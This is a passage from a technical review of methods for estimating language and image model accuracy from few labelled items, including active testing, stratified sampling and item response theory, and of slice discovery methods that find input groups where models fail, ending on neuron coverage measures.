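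Bias is easy to overlook when researchers report only the total error. *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (Zhu, Wu and Xu, 2026) demonstrates this with an older active-testing method for classifiers, which groups items by the class the model predicts and starts from the model's confidence. On the image dataset CIFAR-100, the method's root-mean-square error with 20 labels was 0.089, slightly better than 0.098 for random sampling. With 80 labels, its error had fallen only to 0.074, while random sampling had reached 0.050. More labels reduce random variation but not necessarily bias. Huang and colleagues' area measure combines the two, so it can't show how much of AcTracer's error is bias.

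AcTracer also saves labels without saving much computation. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, point out that it needs the tested model's predictions on the whole pool before choosing any items. This makes sense when grading an answer costs much more than generating it, as with expert review, but makes no sense when the benchmark already has an answer key and the tester wants to avoid running the model on every question.

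### Grouping by a smaller model's uncertainty

Berrada and colleagues avoid clusters altogether. They use a cheap second model, called a surrogate, to predict where the tested model's errors are likely to be large, and they sample those items more often. To correct for this, they give each result a weight:

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1 / ((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1)

Here N is the pool size, M is the total number of labels, and qₘ is the probability with which the method chose its m-th item. Under uniform sampling, qₘ is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. Items the method was more likely to choose get lower weights, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

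On four text-classification tasks, this approach reduced estimation error by a median of 32% compared with uniform sampling, across tasks, models and label budgets. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for testing a model with 70 billion. The method can fail when labels are wrong. It did poorly on one dataset of film reviews. Berrada and colleagues examined the 45 items in it on which the tested model's loss was highest and found that 75% were mislabelled. Removing high-loss items fixed the problem.

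Liu and colleagues tried to extend this approach to models that write out their answers, but it did no better than uniform sampling. They attribute this to how the method weights items. If the surrogate is confident about an item that is hard for the tested model, the method rarely selects the item but gives it a very large weight when it does, so a few results can dominate the estimate. They therefore returned to stratified sampling, grouping items by the surrogate's uncertainty.

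The surrogate answers each question ten times. Liu and colleagues group the answers by meaning and compute the semantic entropy, −Σ q log q, where q is the share of answers with a given meaning. The entropy is zero if all ten answers agree and rises as they spread over more meanings. Liu and colleagues put the questions with zero entropy in one group and split the rest into four groups of equal size. The tester draws questions at random within each group, so the estimate stays unbiased.

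To approximate Neyman allocation, they replace the unknown error rate with the surrogate's self-consistency, the share of its ten answers that match the most common one. If the average self-consistency in group h is sₕ, the group receives labels in proportion to

Nₕ(√(sₕ(1 − sₕ)) + 0.75)

where Nₕ is the number of questions in the group. The constant 0.75 stops the group with zero entropy from receiving almost no labels. It also keeps the allocation cautious, since no group can get more than 1.67 times as many labels per question as another.

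Liu and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks with verifiable answers, repeating each sampling experiment 3,000 times. With 70 labels, it reduced the squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling, which makes the standard error about 15% smaller. It matched uniform sampling's precision with an average of 22.9% fewer labels: 28.0% fewer on MMLU-Redux (a corrected version of MMLU), 26.7% on graduate-level science questions, 21.8% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and 15.0% on questions about images. On the science questions, the tested model was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the surrogate was the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano. Neither model's activations are public, so AcTracer could not have run on them.

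A further experiment on MMLU-Redux separates the effects of grouping and allocation. With the same groups, proportional allocation had on average 91.4% of the squared error of uniform sampling, Liu and colleagues' allocation had 83.7%, and exact Neyman allocation, based on the tested model's true results, had 82.8%. Even perfect knowledge of the variances would therefore have added little with these groups, and any large improvement would have to come from better groups. At 100 labels, Liu and colleagues' approximate allocation had a lower error than the exact one (80.7% versus 85.7%), which must be chance and shows that differences of a few points at a single budget mean little.

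The method Liu and colleagues used to divide the entropy values into groups mattered less. K-means left 84.8% of the squared error, and groups of equal size left 84.7%.

### Grouping by the results of earlier models

A public benchmark often comes with results from hundreds of earlier models. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) used such results to reduce several benchmarks to 100 questions per dataset. One of its methods represents each question by the list of earlier models that answered it correctly. The tester chooses how many questions to keep, k-means forms that many clusters, and the question nearest to each cluster's centre becomes its anchor point. A new model answers only the anchor points, and each result is weighted by the size of its cluster. The method adapts work by Vivek and colleagues, who clustered questions by how confident models were in the correct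 answer.

An anchor point works if models that get it right also get the rest of its cluster right. *SparseEval* (2026) finds that many benchmark items have very similar patterns of success and failure across models. But a new model may not follow these patterns. When Maia Polo and colleagues tested 40 models specialized in fields such as biology, finance and code, the estimates from these clusters became noticeably worse.

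Their preferred method uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for standardized tests. It models the probability that model l answers question i correctly as

1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ·θₗ + βᵢ))

where θₗ lists the model's abilities, αᵢ lists how much the question depends on each ability, and βᵢ reflects its difficulty. Maia Polo and colleagues clustered questions by α and β, and also used the formula to predict results on the questions they left out. With 100 of MMLU's 14,000 questions, the estimates were off by about 2 percentage points on average. By comparison, a simple random sample of 100 would miss by about 4 points on average for a model that is 60% accurate. Halving the error by sampling at random would take four times as many questions.

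That is a much larger gain than Liu and colleagues report, but it depends on data that don't exist for a new pool of questions. Maia Polo and colleagues used results from 395 models on the full MMLU benchmark. Their approach reduces the work of repeating an existing test, while AcTracer and Liu and colleagues' method reduce the work of grading new answers.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning More from Less*, consider benchmarks that only ten models have taken. Ten right-or-wrong results per question can form at most 1,024 patterns, so many different questions look identical. They therefore cluster questions by the ten models' activations. They take the last layer's activations at the final output token and train a small network to compress them to 32 numbers that predict whether the answer was correct. They average these numbers over the ten models, cluster the questions by the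 averages and select one question from each cluster. A regression on the ten models' average scores then predicts a new model's results on the remaining questions.

In the main results, RepCore did better than random selection on all three benchmarks, but its advantage over item response theory was less consistent. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, RepCore's estimates from 20 questions were off by 4.7 points on average, compared with 5.7 for item response theory, 6.0 for random selection and 13.4 for anchor points. With 50 questions, the errors fell to 3.2 points for RepCore, 3.4 for item response theory and 3.7 for random selection. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, RepCore and item response theory were both off by 4.5 points with 50 questions, and random selection was off by 5.4.

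This is evidence that activations contain useful information about which questions are alike. But these activations did not come from the tested model, and Zhang and colleagues trained the representation to predict correctness. K-means on a model's raw activations uses no information about correctness. The regression step may also account for part of the gain.

### Grouping by text embeddings

Text embeddings don't require earlier results or access to the tested model, but their record is mixed. In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) compared ways to choose small subsets of about 16,000 test items for models that process speech. They selected items using 12 models, then measured how closely six other models' scores on the subset correlated with their scores on the full set. Their random baseline gave each of the 40 tasks equal weight.

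| Items selected | Random | Text-embedding clusters | Anchor points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.559 | 0.466 | 0.797 |
| 50 | 0.856 | 0.877 | 0.907 |
| 100 | 0.916 | 0.921 | 0.940 |
| 200 | 0.959 | 0.936 | 0.952 |

Clusters of text embeddings were only slightly better than random selection with 50 or 100 items, and worse with 10, 20, 30 or 200. Anchor points helped most with very few items and no longer had an advantage with 200. Combining text embeddings, sound embeddings and earlier models' scores gave the best results with 50 items or more, reaching 0.934 with 50 items and 0.977 with 200.

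Zhu and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini and five MMLU-Pro subjects to try an active-testing method that groups questions by embeddings. With 60 labels, its root-mean-square error was lower than that of random sampling in physics (0.049 against 0.061), chemistry and law, nearly equal in engineering, and higher in mathematics (0.059 against 0.047).

K-means may not make the best use of embeddings. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) selects prompts by how close their embeddings are to one another. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, about 110 prompts were enough to rank models almost as the full benchmark does, while the k-means baseline kept a median of 422 prompts. According to the paper, such results can depend on how the tester chooses the number of clusters and draws items from them.

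Items can also be clustered by what answering them requires. *Scales++* (2025) rates each item on 16 scales of cognitive demand, such as how much subject knowledge it needs, and clusters items by these ratings. Like tinyBenchmarks, it selects particular items and weights their results by cluster size. Neither method samples at random within clusters, so the proof of unbiasedness does not apply to them.

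### How few items are enough

A small average error can still be too large for comparing models. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, asked how far apart two models' scores on a full benchmark must be before a small subset ranks the models correctly at least 80% of the time. They tested selection methods including anchor points, item response theory and groups based on model confidence, using results from up to 470 models.

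With 10 questions, no method could reliably rank models that were 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro or 4 points apart on BIG-Bench Hard. When two models differed by 2 points on MMLU-Pro, no method ranked them correctly more than 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Telling apart models of similar ability often took as many as 250 questions, and with that many, random sampling was competitive with the other methods. With 500 questions, several methods, including random sampling, correctly ranked models 2 points apart more than 90% of the time.

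The problem is most serious for similar models, which are often the ones developers want to compare. Yauney and colleagues found that if MMLU-Pro is cut to 25 questions, 51% of the comparisons between models with 8 billion parameters are unlikely to give the same result as the full benchmark.

This fits the variance formula. Sampling from every cluster reduces the variance by the same percentage at any sample size, so the standard error falls by more points when the sample is small. A method that removes 20% of the variance lowers a standard error of 5 points to about 4.5, but a standard error of 1 point only to about 0.9. With few labels, the improvement is visible but the estimate is still too rough for close comparisons. A tester who has many labels may prefer a random sample because it is simpler.

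### Internal clusters compared with cheaper groups

None of these published experiments establishes whether internal clusters are better than groups that are easier to obtain. Liu and colleagues criticize AcTracer but did not run it alongside their own method. The two teams also used different models, datasets and measures of error, so their main results are not comparable.

AcTracer's own experiments come closest to testing whether the activations help. One of the five competing methods, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2019, divides the pool by the model's output confidence. It needs no activations and far less computation than AcTracer. AcTracer had the lower error in 28 of 32 combinations, and the median reduction in error was about 16%. But AcTracer also uses output confidence to pick items within clusters, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of the activations.

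The results with the number of clusters fixed at eight suggest that activations alone may add little. AcTracer still used activations to form groups and confidence to pick items, but it beat the simple confidence groups in only 14 of 32 combinations and tied in one. Its advantage therefore depended on searching for a better number of clusters. Huang and colleagues did not apply the same search to text embeddings or confidence scores, which might have benefited just as much.

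Huang and colleagues also tested Li and colleagues' method, which chooses items by the activations of the last hidden layer and had worked well on classifiers. On language models, it had a lower error than the confidence groups in only 10 of 32 combinations. The last layer may be a poor choice for language models, but in these tests a method based on activations usually did worse than one based only on outputs.

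In 28 of 32 combinations, AcTracer also beat a method based on embeddings of the model's answers. That method was a weak baseline because it was designed to choose between models rather than to estimate a score. On TriviaQA, a set of nearly 18,000 trivia questions, the method's error was roughly 10 to 14 times AcTracer's for every model tested.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect groups that are easier to compute to do well. Under proportional allocation, grouping reduces variance only if error rates differ between groups, and a surrogate's uncertainty directly estimates where errors will occur. K-means on activations groups inputs that the model represents similarly, which can include both easy and hard questions. Internal clusters would do better if they isolated kinds of input on which the model is confidently wrong, since neither its own confidence nor a similar surrogate's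 would reveal those errors. Huang and colleagues do not report the error rate in each cluster, so we can't tell whether AcTracer found any clusters like this.

A tester who already has internal clusters can use them at little risk by randomly selecting inputs to label from each cluster, in proportion to its size. The estimate stays unbiased, and the labelled results show roughly how much error rates differ between clusters, and therefore how many labels the method saved. But if the tester only wants an average score and a smaller model's answers are available, the evidence gives no strong reason to collect activations.

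## Experiments on finding groups of inputs where a model fails

Even a precise estimate of a model's average score can hide a group of inputs on which the model does badly. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Given a random X-ray with a collapsed lung and a random one without, the model scored the first higher 87% of the time. But in 80% of the collapsed-lung images, the patient already had a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition. The model scored the collapsed-lung image higher 94% of the time when it showed a drain, but only 77% of the time when it didn't. The model therefore did worse on untreated patients, who are in the most danger.

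The dataset had no labels for chest drains. A radiologist noticed the pattern while reviewing the model's errors, and a radiologist then labelled the test images to measure it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the problem hidden stratification, in which a class contains unlabelled subgroups and the model performs differently on them. Checking the information developers already have about each patient is not enough. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures do not always match that information.

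Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran k-means on the activations of the model's last hidden layer for the collapsed-lung images and compared a cluster with a high error rate to one with a low error rate. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster, so a person comparing the two would probably have noticed the drains.

The same procedure failed on a set of bone and joint X-rays. The model was much worse at detecting degenerative joint disease than other abnormalities. The disease accounted for 43% of the abnormal images, but only 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one.

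### Four ways to search for slices

Slice discovery methods automate this search. Four of the best-known ones differ in whose representation they use and in how the model's errors enter:

| Method | Representation | Role of the model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | The tested model's last hidden layer | The tester compares error rates after clustering |
| Spotlight | The tested model's last hidden layer | The method searches for a region with high loss |
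| Domino | CLIP, a separate model | Labels and predictions help to form the clusters |
| PlaneSpot | The tested model's last hidden layer, reduced to two dimensions | The model's confidence is a third dimension |

**GEORGE.** *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced GEORGE, a method for finding hidden subgroups and then training a better model. It compresses the activations and clusters each class separately, using the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters. Sohoni and colleagues found that k-means often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and that these small clusters were often the rare groups on which the model did badly. GEORGE therefore makes extra clusters and discards those that look spurious.

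On a set of celebrity photographs, a model that classified hair as blond or not was right 95.7% of the time overall but only 40.3% of the time on blond men, its worst subgroup. Its accuracy on the worst cluster found by GEORGE was 56.7%, which was low enough to reveal a problem but higher than its accuracy on blond men. One cluster contained about 88% of the blond men, but they made up only about 14% of its images, so a person looking through it would have seen mostly women.

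GEORGE did better on photographs of skin lesions. In 70% of runs, it found a cluster of harmless lesions in which at least 77% had needed a biopsy for diagnosis, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The labels used for clustering did not record biopsies, and the model did worse on these lesions.

**Spotlight.** d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, do not divide up the whole representation space. They look for one region where the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, is high on average. Each input i, at point xᵢ, gets a weight that falls with its distance from a centre μ:

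kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

The method adjusts μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss, Σ kᵢℓᵢ / Σ kᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the loss on input i and kᵢ is its weight. The total weight must be at least S, which d'Eon and colleagues set to 2% of the dataset for images and 5% for other data. Without this minimum, the region could shrink to the single input with the highest loss. To find further regions, the method reduces the losses of the inputs it has already covered and searches again.

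On Amazon reviews, the first region contained Spanish reviews, which a model trained on English consistently classified as negative. By contrast, the individual reviews with the highest loss were almost all mislabelled. Looking for a region helps because mislabelled items are scattered, while a real weakness can affect many similar inputs. Results on chest X-rays and a question-answering dataset were less clear.

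**Domino.** Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, use embeddings from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, or from similar models for medical data. Domino assumes that each input belongs to one hidden slice j, and that each slice has its own typical embeddings, its own mix of correct labels and its own mix of predictions. It fits the slices by maximising

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

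Here zᵢ is the embedding of input i, yᵢ is its correct label and ŷᵢ is the tested model's prediction. P(j) is the share of inputs in slice j, and P(zᵢ | j) is a normal distribution around the slice's centre. The last two terms are the frequencies of yᵢ and ŷᵢ within the slice.

Suppose two groups of X-rays have similar embeddings and all show collapsed lungs, but the model predicts "collapsed" for one group and "healthy" for the other. Clustering by embeddings alone might put them together. Splitting them makes the predictions in each slice nearly uniform, which raises the last term. The exponent γ controls how much this matters. When γ is zero, Domino groups inputs only by their embeddings, and when γ is very high, it groups them by type of error, even if they have little else in common.

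Domino then chooses a phrase to describe each slice by comparing the slice's average embedding with the embeddings of thousands of candidate phrases. It needs nothing from the tested model except its predictions, so it also works on models whose activations are not public.

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlaneSpot, which compresses the tested model's activations to a two-dimensional map meant to keep similar images close together. PlaneSpot adds the model's confidence in the correct class, multiplied by a weight w, as a third coordinate and clusters the resulting points. It then ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors, so if two clusters have the same error rate, the larger one ranks higher.

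### Experiments with planted failures

Nobody has a complete list of the groups of inputs where a real model fails, so it is hard to know which groups a method has missed. Researchers therefore create failures deliberately and check whether the methods find them.

Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They planted three kinds of slice. A rare slice is a subgroup that makes up 1% to 10% of its class in the training data. A correlation slice arises when the correct answer is linked to something else in the training data, such as a collapsed lung to a chest drain. A noisy-label slice has wrong labels on up to 30% of its items. They kept a trained model only if it was clearly less accurate on the planted slice. They also simulated models whose errors outside the planted slice were random.

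Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, it named 35% to 41% of the slices exactly or with a synonym, depending on the kind of slice. These tests used only the ten inputs that a method placed most firmly in a slice, so a method could score well while finding only a small part of the slice.

A very simple baseline did better than Domino's clustering on correlation slices in photographs. It just sorted inputs by their correct label and the model's prediction. This makes sense if a model relies heavily on a shortcut. For example, when a model uses chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, the collapsed lungs it misses will mostly be those without drains, so a list of these errors comes close to the slice.

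Plumb and colleagues wanted to know every planted slice exactly, so they built SpotCheck, which generates simple pictures of coloured shapes. They trained models to detect whether a picture contains a square. For each model, they chose one to three slices, each defined by a combination of five to seven properties, such as "striped blue squares with orange text on a plain background", and gave the training pictures in those slices the wrong label. The trained models were about 99% accurate outside the slices and almost always wrong inside them.

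Each method could return up to ten groups. A slice counted as found if groups consisting mostly of its pictures together covered most of it, with "most" meaning at least 80% in both cases. Plumb and colleagues also planted slices in two collections of real photographs, COCO and OpenImages, using looser thresholds. The share of planted slices each method found was:

| Method | SpotCheck | COCO | OpenImages |
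|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% | 61% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% | 56% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% | 57% |

A fourth method, Barlow, did worst on all three. Even the best method missed about half of the slices in COCO, although covering half of a slice counted as finding it.

All the methods did worse when a model had more slices, and most did worse on narrowly defined ones. The methods also had particular trouble with slices that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture.

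PlaneSpot often missed slices because it merged them. When it missed a slice, an average of 57% of that slice's pictures were in a group that combined several planted slices. Plumb and colleagues inspected the maps for ten models where this problem was severe. In eight of them the slices were visibly separate, so the clustering step had merged slices that the model's activations distinguished.

PlaneSpot's results also depended on its settings. In a tuning experiment with 20 models, it found 95% of the true slices when the clustering gave a small weight to the model's confidence, but only 57% when it used activations alone. A tester working with a real model can't tune the weight this way, because they have no list of true slices.

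Planted failures may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *GH-ESD* (2025) criticises existing benchmarks for relying on artificial correlations and on tasks with one label per image, which leaves out more complex failures such as failing to detect one object in a crowded scene.

### The model's own representation compared with an outside one

Three of these teams changed only the representation in their method, and their comparisons are the most direct evidence on whether internal clusters help.

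Sohoni and colleagues also clustered embeddings from BiT, an image model trained on a much larger collection, instead of the tested model's activations. On the celebrity photographs, the best cluster for blond men was about 93% blond men, up from about 14%, though it contained fewer blond men in total. The model retrained using these clusters reached 87.3% accuracy on its worst subgroup, compared with 53.7% using clusters from the original model's activations. But on their other three datasets, clustering the model's own activations gave better results.

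Eyuboglu and colleagues ran Domino's clustering on several representations and measured the share of the top ten images that belonged to the slice. With trained models on photographs, CLIP and BiT did equally well, and both beat the tested model's activations by nearly 15 percentage points. The gap was much smaller for correlation slices. On chest X-rays, the tested model's activations did worst for rare and noisy-label slices but were competitive for correlation slices.

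Plumb and colleagues found the opposite on SpotCheck. Domino recovered 64% of the planted slices with CLIP and 80% with the tested model's activations, and the share of its groups that matched none of them fell from 7% to 2%. They suggest that CLIP is better suited to photographs, which resemble its training data, than to generated shapes.

The way Plumb and colleagues planted the slices probably contributed too. A model that gets almost every picture in a slice wrong and almost every picture outside it right must detect which pictures belong to the slice, so its activations must contain that distinction. Other ways of planting failures worked less well. Mislabelling only 30% of a slice's pictures produced all the intended slices in 5 of 50 cases, and leaving the slice out of training never did. SpotCheck therefore tests internal representations on failures in slices that the model has learned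 to recognise.

A similar explanation fits the results for different types of slice. Eyuboglu and colleagues note that a model relying on a correlated property is likely to represent that property. It is less likely to represent what distinguishes a rare subgroup. The results on celebrity photographs do not fully fit this explanation, because outside embeddings still worked much better there even though hair colour and gender are correlated.

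A tester who suspects a shortcut therefore has some reason to cluster the model's own activations. For other failures, embeddings from outside the model are at least as good a starting point, especially since training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation, which can leave the model unable to tell some inputs apart (*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, 2026). Once the tester has the labels, running the same search on both representations takes little extra work.

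### Whether people draw the right conclusions

A group of images is only useful if someone can work out what the images have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether 15 computer science students with machine learning experience could do this. The study used a model that detects objects in COCO photographs, and the researchers did not plant any failures.

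The researchers generated 20 groups with Domino, 20 with PlaneSpot and 20 by randomly choosing misclassified images. The random groups represent what a developer could do without slice discovery. Each group contained images of one kind of object, such as trains or broccoli. Participants saw 20 images from a group and wrote a hypothesis describing the kind of image they thought the model did badly on. Three people did this for each group, without knowing which method had produced it, giving 180 hypotheses.

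To check a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to look for images that matched the description, then confirmed the matches by hand. They called the hypothesis correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on that kind of object in general. They found at least 15 matching images for 136 of the 180 hypotheses. Of these, 73% were correct for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors.

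Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The success of the random groups means that people can learn a fair amount just by reading through errors. Domino's lead over PlaneSpot can't be attributed to CLIP alone, since the two methods also cluster differently. The check left out descriptions with few matching images, which may have removed some of the rarest failures.

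Participants often disagreed about what a group showed. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups, and each gave a different one for 30%. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of a group's 20 images were about as likely to be correct as descriptions overall (60%, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot groups).

This happens because slice discovery methods look for errors. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises 90% of photographs of zebras with people. Suppose there are 200 such photographs and a method returns only the 20 that the model gets wrong. Someone looking at those 20 would naturally but wrongly conclude that the model fails on most photographs of zebras with people.

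Searching through many groups also turns up some with high error rates by chance. If a model fails on 20% of inputs at random, and a tester examines 1,000 random groups of 20, two or three of them will have an error rate of at least 50%. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) makes this point about language models. It lists groups found by an automated search over question-answering tests, including a combination of three properties that had a 95% error rate, but treats them as candidates, not confirmed findings. It also warns that a high error rate for a combination does not show that each property contributes to the errors.

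The remedy in both cases is to write down the suspected weakness, collect new inputs that fit the description without regard to whether the model gets them right, and measure the model's error rate on them.

### Defining a coherent slice by its neighbours

Some newer methods try to make the groups, or slices, more consistent. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, connect each input to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space of another pretrained model. They define a slice's manifold compactness as the number of these connections that stay inside the slice, divided by the number of inputs in it. Unlike k-means, which favours round clusters, this measure can give a high score to a long or curved slice, as long as each member is close to others in the slice.

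Their method, MCSD, gives each input a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

The first term rewards inputs with a high loss ℓᵢ. The second rewards choosing inputs that are connected, where qᵢⱼ is 1 if input j is one of the nearest neighbours of input i and 0 otherwise. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The total weight cannot exceed a fixed share of the dataset, and the inputs with the highest weights form the slice.

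Yu and colleagues tested MCSD on 886 public settings from Eyuboglu and colleagues' benchmark. The share of the top ten inputs that belonged to the planted slice was:

| Method | Correlation slices | Rare slices | Noisy-label slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |

PlaneSpot came last here after coming first in its designers' own tests, so rankings from one set of planted failures do not carry over to another. Yu and colleagues also compare the methods by manifold compactness, but the planted slices provide better evidence because MCSD directly maximises compactness and is bound to have an advantage on it.

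MCSD also works on text. On a set of online comments, a classifier recognised 61.2% of toxic comments overall but only 25.2% of those in the slice that MCSD found. ChatGPT compared ten comments from the slice with ten other toxic comments and described those in the slice as criticising conservatism and defending marginalised groups. Yu and colleagues conclude that the classifier tends to miss toxicity in comments that are very positive about minorities. They read the comments to check the description but did not test the conclusion on new comments, so it could be the same kind of mistake as the one about zebras.

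Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue that an explanation from a separate model may have little to do with why the tested model failed. Their method, *CB-SLICE*, therefore uses the tested model's own concept predictions instead of outside embeddings. It works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" for a skin lesion, and then predict the answer from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE estimates how much changing each predicted concept would change the answer, then clusters the model's errors by its predictions for the most influential concepts.

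This method connects each slice to a step in the model's computation, and Konforti and colleagues report that it recovers known biases better than earlier methods. But it requires an unusual kind of model, and its slices can only involve concepts on the list the developers used for training.

### Applications to language models

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. *BehaviorBox* (2025) looks for kinds of text on which one language model does better than another. It notes that earlier slice-finding work covered only a few narrow language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive.

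*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of representing online comments using Llama 3.1 8B's internals, activations from the second-to-last layer and sparse autoencoder features from the last layer. A person labels whether selected comments belong to a slice, and a small classifier trained on those labels identifies the rest of the slice. The system usually selects the comments the classifier is least certain about, which required fewer labels than random selection.

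Neither raw activations nor features were clearly better. For comments that readers had marked "disagree", a small neural network reached 85.8% accuracy with raw activations and 82.2% with features. A simpler linear classifier reached 81.0% with raw activations and 83.0% with features. The neural network on raw activations needed careful tuning, while the linear classifier on features needed little or none.

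These groups came from existing annotations, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how often Llama failed on them. The experiment therefore shows that internal representations can help recognise a group that a person has already described, which is easier than discovering an unknown weakness. Sparse autoencoders can also produce a separate score for each concept, and Bohacek and colleagues use them this way.

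Other methods do not use the tested model's activations. *PROMPT2BOX* (2026) uses outside embeddings to look for groups of prompts that 17 language models handle poorly. It compares ordinary embeddings, which represent a prompt as a point, with embeddings that represent it as a box, so that a general request can contain a more specific one. Both were tested on how consistent a model's scores are among neighbouring prompts. For GPT-4, points improved on a random baseline by 6.2% and boxes by 18.0%. For Falcon-40B, points did better, at 11.1% against 7.9%. Similarity in wording or meaning therefore helps only modestly in predicting where a model will do badly.

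*FailureScope* (2026) groups tasks mostly by which models fail them, an approach similar to the anchor points Maia Polo and colleagues used to shorten benchmarks. It finds 25 clusters and reports that this information organises failures better than task content. Most clusters (86.7%) include tasks from more than one benchmark, so a tester looking at each benchmark separately would miss them. But the silhouette score was only 0.119, which means the clusters overlap heavily.

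These studies do not show whether a language model's own activations are better than outside embeddings for finding its failures. Testing this would require an experiment like those on images, where the failures are known in advance, that runs the same search on both representations.

### The need for labelled errors

All of these methods need information about where the model went wrong. Spotlight and MCSD use the loss on each input, Domino uses the correct label and the prediction, and PlaneSpot uses the model's confidence in the correct answer. GEORGE can form clusters without this information, but it needs the class labels, and the tester still has to grade answers to find out which clusters the model does poorly on. For a language model that writes long answers, this grading may be the most expensive part of the test.

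The methods also work only with inputs that the tester already has. *FailureAtlas* (2025) makes this objection to earlier slice discovery and instead writes new prompts to look for failures in image-generation models. If a kind of request makes up 0.1% of use, a random test set of 5,000 items will contain about five examples. Spotlight's search on images required a slice to cover at least 2% of the data, and with that minimum, a search of this test set would have to group those five examples with at least 95 other items.

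## Studies of whether internal coverage tracks test quality

Slice discovery needs graded answers, but a tester can compute neuron coverage and related measures without them. These measures rest on the assumption that inputs which exercise more of a model's behaviour are more likely to uncover errors. Guo and colleagues reviewed 89 papers on the subject and still list this link as an open challenge.

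### From lines of code to neurons

Programmers measure code coverage because a test cannot reveal a bug in a line that never runs. This measure is almost useless for a neural network, whose behavior depends mainly on its learned numbers rather than its code. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that a single random input ran 100% of the code in most of the systems they tested but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They therefore proposed counting the neurons a test activates instead of the lines it runs.

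In their measure, neuron coverage, a neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t on at least one input in the test set. Coverage is the number of covered neurons divided by the total. Suppose a network has four neurons and the test set has two inputs:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Input 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

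With a threshold of 0.5, the inputs cover A, C and D, so coverage is 75%. Coverage rises to 100% with a threshold of 0.25 and falls to 25% with 0.75. This weakens the analogy with code, because whether a neuron counts as "active" depends on a number the tester picks, while whether a line of code ran does not.

Counting neurons one at a time also misses combinations. Pei and colleagues describe a network that sorts images into faces and cars and mistakes a clown's red nose for part of a car. To expose the error, a test image has to activate the "nose" neuron and the "red" neuron together. But an ordinary face and a red car activate the two neurons separately, so a suite with those two images covers both neurons without exposing the error. Counting combinations would fix this, but a layer with 4,096 neurons already has more than eight million pairs.

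### Finer measures

K-multisection coverage divides each neuron's output range into k equal sections instead of using a single threshold. The tester finds the range by running the training data through the network and recording each neuron's lowest and highest output. Coverage is the share of all sections that at least one test input reaches. If each of the four neurons in the example ranges from 0 to 1 and k is 4, there are 16 sections. The two inputs reach two sections each for A, B and D and one for C, so coverage is 7/16, or 44%.

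Other measures count neuron outputs outside the range seen in training, which *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes as the neurons' corner-case regions. Boundary coverage counts outputs above or below that range, and strong activation coverage counts only those above it.

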